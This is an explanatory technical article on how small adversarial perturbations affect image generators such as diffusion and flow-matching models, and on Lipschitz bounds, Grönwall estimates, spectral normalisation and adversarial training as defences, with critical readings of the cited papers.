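# Lipschitz bounds and adversarial training as defences for image generators

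## How small perturbations steer image generators

Image generators are neural networks that produce pictures, usually from random noise combined with a text prompt or an existing photograph. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Like other neural networks, a generator can react strongly to an adversarial perturbation, a size-limited change to an input chosen to alter the output as much as possible or push it towards a target. Much of the research on such perturbations concerns image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "lorry". A change almost invisible to a person can flip a classifier's label. Researchers have carried two defences over from classifiers to generators. A Lipschitz bound limits how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input. Adversarial training exposes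 the network to harmful perturbations during training.

### The main types of generator

An autoencoder has two networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers, called the latent code, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that code. A plain autoencoder makes a poor generator because random codes usually decode to meaningless pictures (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). The variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping those distributions close to a simple one, often a standard Gaussian. A trained VAE can then reconstruct a photograph or turn a random code into a new picture.

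A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses a generator to turn random noise into a picture in a single pass, without an encoder. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real.

Diffusion models work in many small steps. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

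$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so $x_t$ is almost pure noise when $t$ is large. A network called the denoiser learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. Up to a scaling factor, this estimate is also the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, which points towards more probable images. Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise and removing some of the estimated noise at each step until an image remains. The partly denoised image between two steps is the sampling state. *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that VAEs and GANs need one evaluation of the network where diffusion needs many. Each evaluation in diffusion takes the result of the previous one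 as its input, so an early error has many chances to grow.

Running all these steps on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into the latent space of an autoencoder. With a downsampling factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The denoiser works on that grid, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels in a single pass. A separate encoder processes the text prompt, and its output enters the denoiser's intermediate layers through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on each part of the text.

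Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) describes the method as learning a velocity field, which gives a direction and speed of travel for every point and time. In the common straight-line version, the network learns to predict $x-z_0$ from the intermediate point $z_t=(1-t)z_0+tx$, where $z_0$ is a source sample and $x$ is an image. To generate an image, the sampler starts from a source sample and follows the predicted velocity in small steps. The source is often pure noise, but it can also be a picture. In *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026), Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues start one of their two face-restoration models from the damaged photograph with some noise added.

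Current image generators combine several networks. SD3.5, FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1, the text-to-image models used in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026), each have a text encoder, a denoising network trained by flow matching, and a VAE that converts between latents and pixels. A perturbation may therefore pass through quite different networks before it reaches the image.

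### Where a perturbation can enter

An attacker needs a way to place the perturbation and, separately, a way to work out what it should be. The table covers placement.

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | What placing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied photograph | Pixels of a picture that someone will edit, restore or encode | Supplying or publishing the picture |
| Latent code | The numbers that go into the decoder | Running the decoder on a chosen code |
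| Starting noise | The random input to the sampler | Running the sampler, or an interface that accepts chosen noise |
| Sampling state | The partly denoised image between two steps | Control of the sampling loop |
| Prompt or other condition | Words, their numerical encoding, or a guiding image | Ordinary use for words and images; access to the model's internals for the encoding |

How an attacker computes the perturbation depends on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only query the model or, as *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds, prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model. For diffusion models, *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes an intermediate, grey-box attacker who can extract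 the denoiser's outputs at each step but has no access to the weights. White-box conditions are common in practice because developers of open models publish their code and weights.

The input photograph is the easiest place to introduce a perturbation. Some people perturb their own photographs before publishing them, to keep diffusion models from editing them. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), a survey of these methods, notes the objection that they unrealistically assume white-box access to the editing model. Encoding can amplify a perturbation. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that white-box adversarial examples hardly differed from the originals in pixels but differed much more after an encoder mapped them into latent space.

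There is evidence on how both ordinary and hostile changes to the starting noise affect the picture. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CCS*, studied DDIM, a sampler that adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise determines the picture. When they changed the noise by small or moderate amounts, the picture changed almost in proportion. Their analysis explains this by showing that a small step of size $\lambda$ in direction $\Delta x$ changes the output by approximately $\lambda\,\gamma\,\Delta x$, where $\gamma$ is a matrix that depends on the starting point. The response is linear along any one direction, but its steepness can differ greatly between directions. The experiments drew directions at random, whereas an attacker would look for the steepest one.

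*You Only Look One Step* (2025) optimised the starting noise until a classifier mislabelled the resulting picture. It clipped the change to each number in the noise to between −0.1 and 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. The pictures changed only slightly, but the classifier still failed. The damage may therefore not be visible in the picture and may show up only in a system that processes the picture afterwards.

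The sampling state is harder for an outsider to reach. Grey-box access lets someone read it, but changing it requires control of the sampling loop, and anyone who has that could usually replace the picture outright. Perturbations of the state are also worth studying because they arise without an attacker. In training, the denoiser receives real images with added noise, but in generation it receives its own earlier output. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to errors in the learned score and to the finite size of the sampling steps. A model that is robust to deliberate perturbations of the state might also be more robust to its own errors.

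Unlike the other inputs, a prompt is made of discrete words, so an attacker can swap or misspell a word but cannot change it by an arbitrarily small amount. The prompt's encoding is continuous, as is a guiding photograph. A change to the starting noise enters the sampler only at the beginning, while a change to a condition, such as the prompt or photograph, alters the network's prediction at every step.

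### Size, gain and attack algorithms

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a limit of $\ell_\infty = 8/255$ for its attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. Under this limit, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so a perturbation that uses the full limit everywhere has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74. Because $\ell_2$ norms grow with the size of the picture, some researchers divide by the square root of the number of values. Hotegni and colleagues limit this root-mean-square change to 0.01 on pixels scaled from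 0 to 1, which is an $\ell_2$ norm of roughly 8.9 at 512 × 512 pixels.

Gain relates the damage to the effort. If $R(y)$ is the output for input $y$, the gain of a perturbation is

$$G(y,\delta)=\frac{\|R(y+\delta)-R(y)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

Both runs must use the same random numbers, because otherwise the ratio would include the generator's ordinary random variation. A gain of 1 means the output changes as much as the input. Hotegni and colleagues attacked existing face-restoration systems and measured mean gains of 4.99 for OSDFace and 12.82 for ELIR. At a gain of 12.82, a root-mean-square change of 0.01 in the input becomes about 0.13 in the output, or about 33 brightness levels.

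An attack is untargeted if the attacker seeks any large change in the output, and targeted if the attacker seeks an output close to a chosen target, such as a particular image or label. The same algorithms work for both, with a different quantity to maximise or minimise.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the input once, then moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the size limit after each one. Both need gradients, and computing an exact gradient for a diffusion model requires backpropagating through every sampling step. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) needs only queries to the model. It evaluates the model at two points on either side of the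 current input along a random direction, estimates the slope from the difference between the results, and takes a step within the size limit. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used SPSA to check whether a model was robust or only seemed so because its gradients were no use to an attacker.

Hotegni and colleagues ran a modest SPSA search of 20 rounds with two queries each. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that any attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk. If the measured gain is 5, the worst case is at least 5 but could be higher.

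### The two defences

The intuition behind defences, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of an early attack toolkit, is to make the model smoother, so that small changes in the input have less effect. The Lipschitz constant expresses smoothness as a number. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|\le L\,\|a-b\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$. The function $f(x)=3x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 3: the inputs 2.0 and 2.1 lie 0.1 apart, and the outputs 6.0 and 6.3 lie 0.3 apart. No perturbation can have a gain above $L$. A proved upper limit on $L$ therefore gives a certificate, a guarantee that covers every perturbation of a given size, including those that no attack has found. The price is that one steep spot determines the constant for the whole function. If a network has a gain of 0.5 almost everywhere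 and 10 in a narrow region, its Lipschitz constant is at least 10. Engineers can obtain a bound from the network's design, for example through spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of each layer.

Adversarial training changes the examples from which the network learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as robust optimisation, which leads to a min-max problem:

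$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the most harmful perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$ for each training example. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network does well even on the perturbed example. In practice, PGD or a similar method carries out the inner search and finds only an approximate maximum, so the trained network has no certificate. The search also makes standard adversarial training slower, although Wang and colleagues used a variant that they describe as needing no extra computation.

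GAN training and adversarial training are both min-max problems, and the shared word "adversarial" causes confusion. The maximisation in a GAN adjusts the discriminator's weights, whereas in adversarial training it adjusts a perturbation of the input and does not require a second network. Wang and colleagues added a footnote to distinguish the two. The autoencoder of Rombach and colleagues, for example, is trained with an "adversarial objective", but this refers to a GAN-style discriminator that makes reconstructions look realistic and is not designed to protect against perturbed inputs.

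### Why a generator's output has to move

A defence for an image generator should prevent changes in the output that are far out of proportion to the change in the input. A classifier under attack has the simpler goal of giving the same label as before. A generator that gave the same picture for every input would meet that standard perfectly, with a gain of zero, but it would be useless, because different noise should yield different pictures and an edited photograph should yield an edited result.

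The classifier's goal of keeping its output unchanged under small perturbations is harmful inside a diffusion model. Suppose that $\delta$ shifts the sampling state from $x_t$ to $x_t+\delta$ while the clean image stays the same. By the mixing formula, the noise in the state is now $\epsilon+\delta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so a correct noise estimate has to change by the added term. If training held the noise estimate fixed, the model's estimate of the clean image would shift by $\delta/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is ten times $\delta$ when $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$.

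Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, draw the same distinction. Adversarial training for classifiers enforces invariance, meaning the output stays fixed when the input is perturbed, whereas diffusion models need equivariance, meaning the output shifts with the input. On artificial three-dimensional data with a known distribution, they found that training for invariance made the generation process diverge.

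Learning to remove noise does not by itself make a denoiser robust to small perturbations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that clean images with added random noise of size 8/255 ended up further from the originals after passing through the model. The distance shrank only when the perturbations were very large.

### What the quality metrics measure

Any defence may reduce image quality, which the experiments repeatedly measure with three metrics. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares an output with a reference picture pixel by pixel, in decibels, and higher is better. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 gives 40 dB. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two pictures through the internal responses of a trained network, and lower means they look more alike. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets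 of pictures by running both through a classifier, summarising each set's features by their mean and covariance, and measuring the distance between the summaries. Lower is better.

PSNR, LPIPS and FID, as normally used, do not test stability. PSNR and LPIPS compare the output for an unperturbed input with a reference, so they don't measure how the output would change for a nearby input. FID compares sets of images without tracking which output belongs to which input. If a tiny perturbation made a face-restoration model return each person's face to somebody else, the set of output pictures would be the same, and so would the FID. Hotegni and colleagues also criticise all three metrics because a model can score well and still return very different faces for two nearly identical photographs. They therefore report gain alongside the quality scores, and also use LPIPS to compare the output before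 an attack with the output after it.

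## How a Lipschitz bound limits a perturbation during sampling

A diffusion sampler runs its network many times, so a limit on how far the finished picture can move has to come from limits on the individual steps. Let $F_t$ be the step that turns the sampling state $x_t$ into $x_{t-1}$, and let $L_t$ be its Lipschitz constant. Two runs that lie a distance $d$ apart before the step lie at most $L_t d$ apart after it. The next step multiplies the distance by at most $L_{t-1}$, and so on down to the picture:

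$$\|x_0'-x_0\|\le L_T\,L_{T-1}\cdots L_1\;\|x_T'-x_T\|$$

Small departures from 1 compound quickly. Over 50 steps, a constant of 1.02 per step allows the distance to grow up to 2.7 times, and a constant of 1.1 allows it to grow up to 117 times. With 0.98 per step, the distance shrinks to at most about 0.36 of its original size. A perturbation that enters at step $k$ passes through only the last $k$ steps, so the product of their constants limits its growth.

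### Errors, guidance and measured step sizes

The same reasoning covers mistakes that the sampler makes by itself. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Editing on the Generative Manifold*, study editors that first work out which starting noise would reproduce a photograph and then regenerate it with changes. The recovered noise is never quite right, and each step of the real sampler misses the ideal step by some amount, at most $\delta_k$ at step $k$. If $e_t$ is the distance between the ideal and the actual state, then $e_{t-1}\le L_t e_t+\delta_t$, because the step stretches the old error and adds a new one. Applying this repeatedly gives

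$$e_0\le\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}L_t\Big)e_T+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{k-1}L_t\Big)\delta_k$$

An error made at the first step of generation ($k=T$) passes through all the later steps, which can amplify it, while an error made at the last step ($k=1$) enters the image unamplified.

Stronger prompt guidance raises the Lipschitz bound on each sampling step. Text-to-image samplers commonly estimate the noise twice, with and without the prompt, and multiply the difference by a guidance scale $s$. The step then has the form $a_tx_t+b_t[\epsilon_u+s(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u)]$, where $\epsilon_c$ uses the prompt and $\epsilon_u$ does not. If both estimates have a Lipschitz constant of $K_t$, Hu and colleagues bound the step's constant by $|a_t|+|b_t|K_t(1+s)$. Their proof assumes that the difference $\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u$ also has a constant of $K_t$, but it can be as large as $2K_t$. Without that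 extra assumption, the factor $1+s$ should be $2s-1$ for any $s\ge1$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the factor is 14, not 8.5. Both bounds grow with $s$, so a sampler that follows the prompt more strictly may also amplify perturbations more.

A step of DDIM, the sampler that adds no fresh noise, can be written as $x_{t-1}=A_tx_t+B_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. The step multiplies a very small perturbation by the matrix $A_t+B_tJ_t$, where $J_t$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the noise estimate with respect to the image. The spectral norm of $A_t+B_tJ_t$, the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, is the step's local gain, or local Lipschitz constant. In *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models*, Zhong, Yan and Zhang (2025) estimated this gain for a DDIM model trained on CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 generated samples, and found values above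 1 at all timesteps. They conclude that errors tend to grow exponentially.

The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because the product of the steps' norms can overstate how much a perturbation grows. Suppose one step doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next step does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, yet the two steps together leave every perturbation unchanged. A perturbation keeps growing only if each step stretches it along a direction that the next step also stretches. Checking this requires multiplying the Jacobians before taking the norm.

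As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues refine the output of each step with an inner iteration whose Lipschitz constant is below 1, and argue that the total error then grows linearly with the number of steps. Their bound for a single step still contains $A_t\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the error from the previous step, so, contrary to what they suggest, the derivation does not show that refinement stops errors from carrying over between steps. They did observe smaller errors across the timesteps with only one refinement per step.

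### The continuous bound

In a flow model, the state $z_t$ follows a velocity field, $dz_t/dt=v(z_t,t)$, from a source sample at $t=0$ to an image at $t=1$. Suppose $v$ is $\rho$-Lipschitz in its state at every time, which means that the velocities at two states $a$ and $b$ differ by at most $\rho\|a-b\|$. Run the model from two starting points and let $d(t)$ be the distance between the runs. Each state is its starting point plus the accumulated velocity, so subtracting one from the other and taking norms gives

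$$d(t)\le d(0)+\rho\int_0^t d(s)\,ds$$

Grönwall's inequality turns this into an explicit limit. Call the right-hand side $u(t)$. Its derivative is $\rho\,d(t)$, which is at most $\rho\,u(t)$, so $u(t)e^{-\rho t}$ can never increase. It starts at $d(0)$, and therefore

$$d(t)\le u(t)\le e^{\rho t}d(0),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d(1)\le e^{\rho}d(0)$$

Hotegni and colleagues prove the bound this way for their face-restoration model that starts from the damaged photograph. The last column of the table gives the bound for a root-mean-square change of 0.01, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

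| $\rho$ | Largest growth factor $e^\rho$ | Largest change in the output, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 19 |
| 5 | 148 | 378 |

At $\rho=5$ the certificate is empty, because the permitted change exceeds the whole brightness range.

The proof covers the exact flow, but a real sampler takes a finite number of steps. The same bound holds for the simplest solver, Euler's method. With $N$ equal steps, each step adds $v/N$ to the state and stretches distances by a factor of at most $1+\rho/N$. By the product bound, all $N$ steps together stretch them by at most $(1+\rho/N)^N$, which is below $e^\rho$ for positive $\rho$. For ten steps at $\rho=2$, this bound is 6.19, below the 7.39 in the table.

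The bound is smaller for perturbations that arrive late and for fields that are steep only some of the time. A change to the state at time $s$ has only $1-s$ left to grow, so the factor is $e^{\rho(1-s)}$. If the constant varies with time, Grönwall's inequality gives a factor of $\exp\int_0^1\rho(t)\,dt$ over the full run, which depends only on the constant's average. A field with a constant of 10 for a tenth of the run and 1 for the rest has an average of 1.9, which limits growth to a factor of about 6.7. Using the worst value throughout would give a factor of about 22,000.

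### When the condition changes

A guiding photograph or the encoding of a prompt enters the velocity at every moment, so it needs a second constant. Write the velocity as $v(z,t;y)$ and suppose that replacing the condition $y_1$ by $y_2$, at a fixed state, changes it by at most $\rho_c\|y_2-y_1\|$. Let $\Delta=\|y_2-y_1\|$. To compare the two runs, Hotegni and colleagues split the difference in velocity into a part due to the state and a part due to the condition:

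$$v(z^2;y_2)-v(z^1;y_1)=\big[v(z^2;y_2)-v(z^1;y_2)\big]+\big[v(z^1;y_2)-v(z^1;y_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is at most $\rho\,d(t)$ and the second at most $\rho_c\Delta$. Both runs start from the same noise, so $d(0)=0$ and

$$d(t)\le\int_0^t\big(\rho\,d(s)+\rho_c\Delta\big)\,ds$$

Now add the constant $\rho_c\Delta/\rho$ to the distance and call the sum $D(t)$. It satisfies $D(t)\le D(0)+\rho\int_0^tD(s)\,ds$, the same inequality as before, so $D(1)\le e^\rho D(0)$. Subtracting the constant again leaves

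$$d(1)\le\frac{\rho_c}{\rho}\big(e^{\rho}-1\big)\,\Delta$$

With $\rho=2$ and $\rho_c=0.5$, the factor is $0.25\times6.39$, or about 1.6.

Limiting $\rho_c$ alone does not make such a model stable, because $\rho_c$ controls how much disturbance the changed condition feeds into the run, while $\rho$ controls how much the disturbance grows afterwards. With $\rho_c$ at 0.5, raising $\rho$ from 2 to 5 increases the factor from 1.6 to 14.7. To bring the factor back to 1.6 by reducing $\rho_c$ alone, an engineer would have to cut it to about 0.054, roughly a ninth of its value. Such cuts can only go so far, since a model with $\rho_c=0$ ignores the photograph or prompt completely.

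Both derivations depend on giving the two runs the same random noise. When the model starts from a damaged photograph $y$ plus noise $\sigma\epsilon$, the noise cancels:

$$(y_2+\sigma\epsilon)-(y_1+\sigma\epsilon)=y_2-y_1$$

If the two runs used separate noise draws, their starting points would differ even with an unaltered photograph. At 512 × 512 pixels and $\sigma=0.1$, they would typically lie about 125 apart, while a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.01 has a length of 8.9. In the conditional model, separate draws would make $d(0)$ non-zero and add a term $e^\rho d(0)$ unrelated to the condition. If a sampler adds fresh noise at every step and both runs receive the same noise, it cancels in each difference and the product bound holds unchanged. The model can still produce varied pictures, because a user can draw new noise for each one.

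### Why the bounds can be far too pessimistic

Neither Grönwall bound can be improved without further assumptions. The field $v=\rho z$ multiplies the distance between any two states by exactly $e^\rho$, and $v=\rho z+\rho_cy$ attains the conditional bound. But $v=-\rho z$ has the same Lipschitz constant as $\rho z$ and multiplies every distance by $e^{-\rho}$. At $\rho=5$, $v=\rho z$ multiplies a perturbation by 148, while $v=-\rho z$ multiplies it by 0.007.

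The constant is blind to this difference because it measures only how much two velocities differ, and not whether the difference drives the states apart or together. A one-sided Lipschitz constant takes direction into account. It is a number $\mu$ for which

$$(a-b)\cdot\big(v(a,t)-v(b,t)\big)\le\mu\,\|a-b\|^2$$

for all states and times. The distance then grows by at most $e^\mu$, and $\mu$ can be negative: it is $\rho$ for the first field and $-\rho$ for the second. For restoration this is more than a technicality. The bound $e^\rho$ can never fall below 1, yet Hotegni and colleagues measured mean gains of about 0.5 in flow models that start from the photograph, albeit under a modest attack.

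Later steps may also undo the effects of early errors. *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score* (Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues, 2026) examines this for the distribution of generated images. Standard analyses compare entire sampling paths, and their limit on the effect of an error $\varepsilon$ in the learned score grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of the diffusion process. The paper shows that the leading term need not grow with $T$ if the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which roughly means that no bottleneck separates one region of likely images from another. That term then depends on the square root of the logarithm of the Poincaré constant, which measures how severe the bottlenecks are, and a smaller term in $\varepsilon^2T$ remains. Heavily noised data have almost no bottlenecks, so the final distribution is sensitive mainly to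 errors made towards the end of sampling, when the noise is low.

This result is evidence against treating a large product bound as a prediction. It provides no certificate for an individual image because, like FID, it concerns only the overall distribution.

A more basic problem is that $\rho$ may be infinite. A diffusion model can also generate by following a differential equation, the probability-flow equation, whose velocity contains the score. In *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, Cont (2026) points out that this velocity may fail to be Lipschitz even when the rest of the diffusion process is well behaved. Time runs the other way in diffusion models, with the clean image at $t=0$, and the problem arises near $t=0$. Cont reviews an earlier result for data on a surface of lower dimension than the space around it, where the Lipschitz bound on the score grows like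 $1/t$.

If the velocity's Lipschitz constant behaves like $c/t$, the time-varying bound for a run that stops at a small time $\tau$ is $(T/\tau)^c$. With $c=1$, stopping at a thousandth of the full time allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of 1,000, and this factor grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. Cont constructs an example in which the distribution can evolve in only one way, but the equation does not define a regular flow of individual points from time zero. Stopping slightly early keeps the constants finite, although they may still be too large for a useful certificate.

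### Lipschitz singularities in time

A denoiser has two inputs, the noisy image and a time label that indicates how much noise to expect. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models*, found that many denoisers are extremely sensitive to the label when the image is almost clean. The ideal noise estimate is $\epsilon(x,t)=-\sigma_t\nabla\log q_t(x)$, where $q_t$ is the density of the noisy images and $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the noise level. Its derivative with respect to time is

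$$\frac{\partial\epsilon}{\partial t}=-\frac{d\sigma_t}{dt}\,\nabla\log q_t(x)-\sigma_t\,\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\nabla\log q_t(x)$$

In the common linear, quadratic and cosine schedules, $\bar\alpha_t$ starts at 1 with a non-zero slope, so $\sigma_t$ behaves like $\sqrt{ct}$ near zero. The slope of $\sqrt{ct}$ is $\tfrac12\sqrt{c/t}$, which tends to infinity as $t \to 0$. The first term therefore diverges wherever the score is not zero, and the whole derivative diverges too unless the second term cancels it.

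Yang and colleagues rule out a cancellation by assuming that $q_t$ changes smoothly. This assumption may fail for the thin-surface data in Cont's review, so for photographs the argument depends on measurement as much as on the theorem. They gave a denoiser trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, the same noisy image with two nearby time labels. The average change in the output, divided by the gap between the labels, became extremely large at low noise. Because this is an average, the true Lipschitz constant is at least as large.

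Their remedy, E-TSDM (early timestep-shared diffusion model), gives the network fewer labels. It divides the 100 least noisy of the 1,000 timesteps into five groups of 20 and uses one label for each group, in both training and sampling. The label stays the same within a group, so jumps remain only at the four boundaries between groups and the boundary at timestep 100. The method needs no additional computation. The table shows its effect on FID.

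| Model and sampler | Images generated | FID without E-TSDM | FID with E-TSDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, linear schedule | 10,000 | 9.50 | 6.62 |
| FFHQ, cosine schedule | 10,000 | 27.17 | 26.08 |
| CelebA-HQ, a second set of faces | 10,000 | 8.05 | 6.99 |
| FFHQ, DDIM with 50 steps | 10,000 | 21.80 | 19.34 |
| FFHQ, DDIM with 200 steps | 10,000 | 23.16 | 13.71 |
| FFHQ, latent diffusion | 50,000 | 4.98 | 4.61 |
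| CIFAR-10, EDM (a strong later design) | 50,000 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The improvement appears in every row, but its size varies widely. Yang and colleagues also tried other ways of reducing the derivative. Penalising it lowered the FFHQ score only from 9.50 to 9.18 and left much larger Lipschitz constants than E-TSDM did. Changing the noise schedule so that $\bar\alpha_t$ starts flat improved the score to 8.67 with the linear schedule, but worsened it from 13.79 to 17.48 with the quadratic one, where the change also shifted the noise level across almost the whole process. Lower sensitivity to time probably explains part of the gain in quality, but the experiments do not isolate its effect. Yang and colleagues did not test large text-to-image models, where they warn that shared labels might do harm.

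Sensitivity to the time label is separate from sensitivity to the image, which is the quantity in the product and Grönwall bounds. For standard Gaussian data, for example, the score is $-x$ at every noise level, so the ideal noise estimate is $\sigma_tx$. Its Lipschitz constant in the image is $\sigma_t$, which falls to zero as the image becomes clean, while the derivative of $\sigma_t$ in time goes to infinity there. A denoiser can thus be very steep in one input and almost flat in the other, so a constraint on sensitivity to the time label gives no guarantee about perturbed pixels or latents.

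One experiment connects Lipschitz bounds to perturbations during sampling. Yang and colleagues added small noise to the sampling state at timestep 100 and recorded how far the predicted clean image moved. At a noise scale of 0.2, the ordinary model's error was 42 per cent larger than E-TSDM's. But the noise was random, so the gap may differ under a deliberate attack.

### The singularity as an adversarial weakness

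The workshop paper *Learning to Schedule Resistant to Adversarial Attacks in Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Hong, 2024) treats the singularity as a weakness that attackers can exploit. Hong perturbs the time label in the last steps of DDIM sampling and trains a defence by reinforcement learning. The defence uses the current state to set how much fresh noise to add at each of these steps, which reduces the weight of the unreliable noise estimate in part of the update formula.

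Hong tested the method on models for 64 × 64 CelebA and ImageNet images, with 500 samples per experiment. When the attack and the defence covered only the last 10, 20 or 30 timesteps, the defence made almost no difference. When they covered the last 40, 50 or 60, the defence produced better images than ordinary DDIM under the same attack.

The attack is weak. Hong draws Gaussian noise, multiplies it by 0.01 and clips it at 0.05, but does not search for a harmful value, so the noise is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense. It is also hard to see where this threat would arise, because the sampler sets the time label itself, and an attacker would need control of the sampling loop to alter it.

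The measured benefit might instead arise because choosing the amount of fresh noise separately for each picture improves the pictures even without an attack, and more so when the defence controls more steps. This would produce the same pattern of results, and Hong reports no run of the learned defence without an attack to test it. Q-ALIGN, a model that rates image quality from 1 to 5, supplied both the training reward and the final score, so the defence may have learned to raise that model's ratings in particular. Hong does not report FID or compare the defence with E-TSDM, in which a shifted label that stays within its group has no effect.

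## How networks are given Lipschitz bounds

Any bound on a sampler needs a Lipschitz constant for the network that runs at each step. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for fully connected and convolutional networks, so it is impractical for large ones. Engineers instead bound each layer and combine the results, or train the network to avoid steep regions. Only the layer-by-layer approach can give a certificate, and only if every layer's bound is correct.

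### Multiplying the layer constants

A feed-forward network alternates weight matrices with simple non-linear functions called activations. A matrix $W$ stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm $\sigma(W)$, which is its largest singular value. Common activations, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), never increase the distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the spectral norms:

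$$L\le\sigma(W_K)\,\sigma(W_{K-1})\cdots\sigma(W_1)$$

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output shows how loose this can be. Let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with ReLU in between. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Each matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The bound allows both hidden units to pass on a change in $x$, but ReLU always switches one of them off. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute $|x|$, while the bound rises to 1,024.

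As with successive sampling steps, a change in the input rarely reaches every matrix along the direction that matrix stretches most, so the gap between the bound and the true constant tends to widen with depth.

### Constraints on weights and activations

Spectral normalisation replaces each $W$ with $W/\sigma(W)$, which brings the product bound down to 1 if the division is exact. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid a slow exact calculation of $\sigma(W)$ by using power iteration. They start from a random vector $u$ and repeat

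$$v\leftarrow\frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|},\qquad u\leftarrow\frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|},\qquad \sigma(W)\approx u^\top Wv$$

Each round turns the vectors towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so Miyato and colleagues keep $u$ from the previous step and run only one round per update.

Power iteration can underestimate the norm but never overestimate it, since $\sigma(W)$ is the largest value $u^\top Wv$ can take for unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Dividing by an underestimate leaves the matrix with a norm above 1, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, the method does not give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.9 and the starting vector lies midway between their directions, the estimate after five rounds is 0.99. Miyato and colleagues measured norms of about 1 to 1.05 in most layers of their network,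 but two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. Seven layers, each with a norm of 1.05, can together stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.41.

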